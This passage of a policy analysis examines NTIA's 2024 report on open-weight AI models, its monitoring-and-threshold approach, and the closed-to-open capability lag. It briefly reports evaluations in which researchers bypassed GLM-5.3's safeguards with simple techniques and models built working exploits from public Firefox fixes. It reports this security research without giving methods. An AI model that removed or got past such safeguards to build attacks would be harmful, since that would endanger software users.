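|---|---|---|
| Restrict weights, for example through bans, export controls, licences or compulsory staged release | Makes it harder for criminals and hostile states to build on dangerous models | Slows research, including safety research, and may drive developers abroad. Foreign releases could leave the risk in place |
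| Monitor the risks and prepare to respond | Keeps the benefits of openness while the government gathers evidence and hires experts | Costs the government money, burdens companies and could expose trade secrets. Done badly, it may not reduce the risks much |
| Accept openness, or promote it with subsidies and government purchasing | Imposes the fewest rules and helps small companies and academics | Leaves the government less able to understand or reduce risks, and could put dangerous models in anyone's hands |

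Foreign releases weaken the case for U.S. restrictions most when other countries have models of similar quality. Under a restriction, Americans would then lose the benefits of their own open models and still face the risks of foreign ones. When American developers are well ahead, a restriction could at least delay the spread of a dangerous capability.

Some commenters also argued that the First Amendment protects publishing weights as free speech. The civil society letter cites two cases about encryption. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Another appeals court had reached a similar conclusion in *Bernstein* (1999) but withdrew its opinion when it agreed to rehear the case. The reasoning in *Junger* may not extend to weights, since people cannot read billions of numbers the way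 they read source code. NTIA reported the argument without deciding whether it was correct.

NTIA recommended the second policy. It found too little evidence about marginal risks to conclude either that restrictions were "currently appropriate" or that they "will never be appropriate in the future". The finding is neutral, but in practice it favours release, because developers may publish weights until someone finds stronger evidence. NTIA defended this by arguing that a ban would interfere with the research needed to settle the question. It also admitted that evidence for restricting a model might emerge only after the release of that model or a similar closed one.

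In July 2024, NTIA stated that no AI model, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than they could get from the internet. A year later, OpenAI was treating ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology. The statement is therefore out of date, but NTIA's reasoning about marginal risk does not depend on it.

### Reactions

News coverage made the report sound more favourable to openness than it was. An Associated Press story in Fortune (2024) opened with the claim that the White House was "coming out in favor" of open-source AI. Alan Davidson, who ran NTIA, told the reporter that the government recognised the importance of open systems. He also called for more active monitoring in a statement that MeriTalk quoted.

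Supporters of open models were pleased. Kevin Bankston of CDT told MeriTalk that NTIA had "correctly concluded" that the evidence did not justify new restrictions. In New America's *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance to America’s Economy* (2024), Prem Trivedi praised the focus on marginal risks, and Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, called the report a careful assessment. Their approval was to be expected, as all three organisations had signed the joint letter. Bankston had also helped to develop the test NTIA used, as a co-author of the paper by Kapoor and colleagues. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union also supported NTIA's approach, but wrote in Tech Policy Press that open models should not get a "free pass".

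Commenters who wanted restrictions got only part of what they asked for. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, called for better monitoring and forecasting in its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024), and for keeping the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. NTIA adopted monitoring and left restrictions possible later, but acknowledged that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively.

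## How NTIA's monitoring was meant to work and what became of it

NTIA wanted the government to build the missing capacity to collect evidence about models, evaluate it against thresholds, and then act once the marginal risks of open weights substantially outweighed the marginal benefits.

### Collecting, evaluating and acting

The evidence would come partly from audits. NTIA wanted the government to standardise testing methods, encourage developers to use them, and compel audits where it had the authority. NTIA also wanted criteria for deciding which models need testing before their weights go public. Agencies would also do their own research and fund outside researchers.

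Officials would do much of this testing on closed models. The best closed models were ahead of the open ones, so their abilities were a good guide to what open-weight models could do later. NTIA calls this kind of measurement a leading indicator. If officials waited to test the open-weight model itself, they might learn of a danger too late to prevent its release. They would also compare how fast open and closed models improve, to see when an open model was about to catch up. The method assumes that closed models stay ahead, and it would give no warning if an open-weight model reached a dangerous ability first.

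Officials would keep a portfolio of risks, including unlikely ones. For each risk, they would set one or more indicators, a threshold for each indicator, and a list of possible responses. Some indicators would be technical, such as how well an AI agent can act on the systems around it. Others would be social, such as how many people use a system or how easy it is to buy a dangerous material.

If a model crossed a threshold, NTIA says only that the government should consider intervening and ask whether acting on something other than the weights would deal with the risk better. The government could block all access to the model, allow only hosted access, or leave the model alone and improve email filters or control laboratory materials. NTIA mentions export-control law as a possible basis for restricting weights but does not examine the legal question in detail. This flexibility suits a fast-moving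 technology, but it means developers cannot tell in advance which test result would stop a release.

### Why size is a poor threshold

Meta's Llama 3 8B, released after the executive order, has about 8 billion parameters, which puts it below the order's size limit. NTIA pointed out that it beat the older Llama 2 70B, which is almost nine times as large, on several benchmarks. Monitoring only models above the limit would have covered Llama 2 70B but missed the stronger Llama 3 8B. Some AI tools for designing biological molecules have only hundreds of millions of parameters.

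The amount of computing power used in training has a similar problem, because better algorithms can produce a more capable model with the same amount. NTIA accepted such numbers as a rough way to decide which models to examine more closely. For anything beyond that, it listed other factors to consider, including the training data, the kinds of information a model can process, the number of people who use it and its results on particular tasks. Size does have one practical advantage, since a developer knows it before anyone has tested the model.

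### A worked example of thresholds

In an appendix, NTIA showed how thresholds might work for the risk that AI helps more people make a weapon. The two indicators are how much expertise someone needs to make the weapon with the model's help and how easily they can get the materials. The responses to consider are restricting certain models (both open weights and access to closed models), restricting materials, and controlling how customers fine-tune closed models on sensitive data.

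| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's graduate or hobbyist | Master's graduate | Doctorate holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
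| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | No action |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | No action | No action |

Suppose the materials are lightly regulated, so that suppliers only have to keep track of purchases. If testers find that a model could help only someone with a specialised doctorate to make the weapon, the government does nothing. If a later model could help someone with a specialised master's degree, the government considers restricting either the models or the materials. In the grid, restricting models is never an option when only doctorate holders could use them this way. NTIA does not explain why, but there are few such people, and some might manage without AI.

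NTIA used the grid to illustrate the process and left the real thresholds to subject-matter experts. The grid leaves out how many people the weapon could kill and what the public would lose if the government restricted the model, although NTIA's own rule for acting requires officials to weigh benefits. It also shows what someone can do with the model but not how much of that is due to the model, which NTIA expected the experts to judge.

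### The policymaking runway

NTIA's name for the time between a capability appearing in leading closed models and in open-weight ones is the "policymaking runway". It is the time officials have to respond. NTIA gave no formula, but its reasoning implies a condition:

time to detect + time to decide < lag between closed and open models

Suppose, using invented numbers, that testers need two months to confirm that a new closed model has a dangerous ability, and the government needs six more to agree on a rule. If open-weight models are twelve months behind closed ones, the rule is ready four months before they have the same ability. If they are five months behind, the rule is three months late, and even instant testing would leave it a month late. Agreeing on the thresholds and responses beforehand would help much more. If that cut the government's decision to one month, the rule would be ready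 in three months, which is soon enough.

The newest measurement leaves even less time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long before an open-weight model's release a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on a general index. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, still the leading open-weight model on 3 December, came out on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. (Raschka also gives a figure of 93 days, which includes the 29 days from Kimi's release to 3 December.) In the invented example, testing alone would take nearly all of the 64 days. For comparison, the executive order gave NTIA 270 days just to write its report.

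The lag depends on which models and abilities people measure. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, dates the abilities of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Barry analyzes GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, for the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports CAISI's result for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

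| Source | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | General | 175 days |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| The Decoder | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |

In 2024, Dean Ball put the gap at 12 to 18 months, and CNAS expected it to widen. Ball's estimate is not comparable with the recent figure of two months, so the difference between them doesn't show that the gap has shrunk. By Raschka's method, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024, the month of NTIA's report. Neither Raschka's series nor AISI's supports the expectation of a widening gap. Raschka's shows no steady trend, as DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi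 K3 was 95. AISI reports that the gap in cyber abilities narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026.

A single figure can also hide large differences between abilities. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 answered 91% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, while Anthropic's closed model Claude Mythos Preview answered 93%. On a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview scored 57%. Officials therefore need to estimate the runway separately for each risk. They can also lengthen the runway by testing closed models before public release, because the measured lags start only at release.

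### What survived the change of government

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. The order had required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Those reports would have supplied some of the evidence NTIA wanted.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, was much more favorable to open weights. It left the choice between open and closed release to developers and said the government should create a supportive environment for open models. It gave NTIA the job of bringing people together to help smaller businesses adopt them. But it also told CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks and to examine Chinese ones. CAISI had been the US AI Safety Institute until the Commerce Department renamed it in June, and NTIA had expected it to do much of the testing.

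CAISI has since carried out much of the first two steps. It has tested a series of Chinese open-weight models and compared them with American closed ones. It found, for example, that Kimi K2 Thinking was behind GPT-5 at software engineering and cyber tasks but ahead of earlier open-weight models. CAISI can work quickly. Its assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated about three weeks after the model's release. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, also lists an agreement under which CAISI supports the evaluation of AI that federal agencies buy.

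CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 reports scores and compares models, but it gives no threshold at which the government would act. CAISI tested the model with its built-in safeguards in place, although it acknowledged that users can remove them. Its findings on safeguards therefore show how easily someone can misuse the model through prompts alone, and an attacker who removed the safeguards could go further.

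The Commerce Department's 2026 order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5 applied to closed models, not to open weights.

### An early warning that came true

Cyberattacks are the best test so far of whether closed models give useful warning. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which it called the first model able to build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish by itself. Anthropic gave access only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

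Open-weight models followed within months. In July, the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 and published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) four days before the model's weights were due. They had it attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models succeeded in six and seven. The network was weakly defended and contained a deliberate way in, so the result is little evidence of how Kimi K3 would perform against a well-protected company. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

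Z.ai was more cautious with GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at exploiting security flaws. The delay seems to have achieved little. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past the safeguards 64–100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

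Mozilla publishes the code of security fixes for its Firefox browser before it sends the fixes to users. Researchers at Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 study these fixes, work out the flaws behind them and build attacks on six recent versions of Firefox (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). The attacks could have stolen a user's files and saved passwords as soon as the user opened a malicious web page. The computing cost about $1,000. This controlled experiment shows what the model can do but not how often criminals use it this way.

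In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) described a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures that autumn, which some people called "Black October". He thought the strain on emergency security teams looked like "the system working". A disclosure often means that defenders found the flaw first, and the wave does not by itself show that open-weight models caused more attacks.

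NTIA had acknowledged that evidence for a restriction might come too late. In this case the closed model came first and gave about four months' warning. But the warning could not have led to the kind of restriction NTIA had in mind, because the US government has no authority over what a company in Beijing publishes. It was useful mainly for defence, and AISI describes the lag as a short period in which defenders with the best closed models can prepare.

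Another warning came on 1 December 2026, when AISI reported that OpenAI's closed models GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. Nobody had planted a way into the network. However, it had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. If open-weight models remain four to seven months behind, they will be able to do the same by about the middle of 2027. This projection could easily be wrong. AISI had cautioned in July that its measured lag did not show whether open-weight models would repeat the latest jumps in ability.

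### The evidence on biology

The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI found that AI models outperformed PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. It estimated that open-weight models were four to eight months behind closed ones overall. If the same lag applies to biology, open-weight models would have reached that level during 2026.

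CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested. But CAISI graded the answers only for compliance and detail. A long, confident answer can be wrong, so the result is evidence of weak safeguards rather than of dangerous knowledge.

None of this is enough to place a model in NTIA's grid, which depends on whether a hobbyist or a graduate could make a weapon with the model's help. A model can give expert advice that a beginner cannot carry out in a laboratory. Officials would have to test how much the advice improves a beginner's practical work, using harmless substitutes for the real materials to keep the tests safe.

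### Washington turns to Chinese models

The release of Kimi K3 made Chinese open-weight models a political issue. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* describes US policymakers considering restrictions on them while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that people should use excellent open models. In September 2026, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* reported on a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

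An investigation published on 20 November by the Republican chairmen of two House committees found that Chinese open-weight models were already in wide use across the American economy, that much of this use was hard to track, and that no American open-weight model could compete at the same price and performance (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) names Airbnb, DoorDash and the owner of the coding tool Cursor among the users. The chairmen compared the models to Huawei network equipment, which small American carriers kept buying because it was cheap and worked well, and which later cost billions of dollars to remove. A company can probably replace a model more easily than a carrier can replace its equipment, but replacing the model becomes harder as the company builds more products on it.

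The chairmen's investigation was mainly about the harm a Chinese model might do to businesses that depend on it, whereas NTIA worried about what people might do with a powerful model. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary tests miss. Its recommendations include building an American alternative and finding out which models are in use, which is close to NTIA's idea of tracking adoption. Telling companies to avoid Chinese models could reduce dependence on them, but a criminal could still download the weights.

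The committee also says that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models, and it wants to penalize developers who do this illicitly. If the finding is right, protecting closed models against extraction could lengthen the lag, giving officials and defenders more time, without restricting any American release of open weights.
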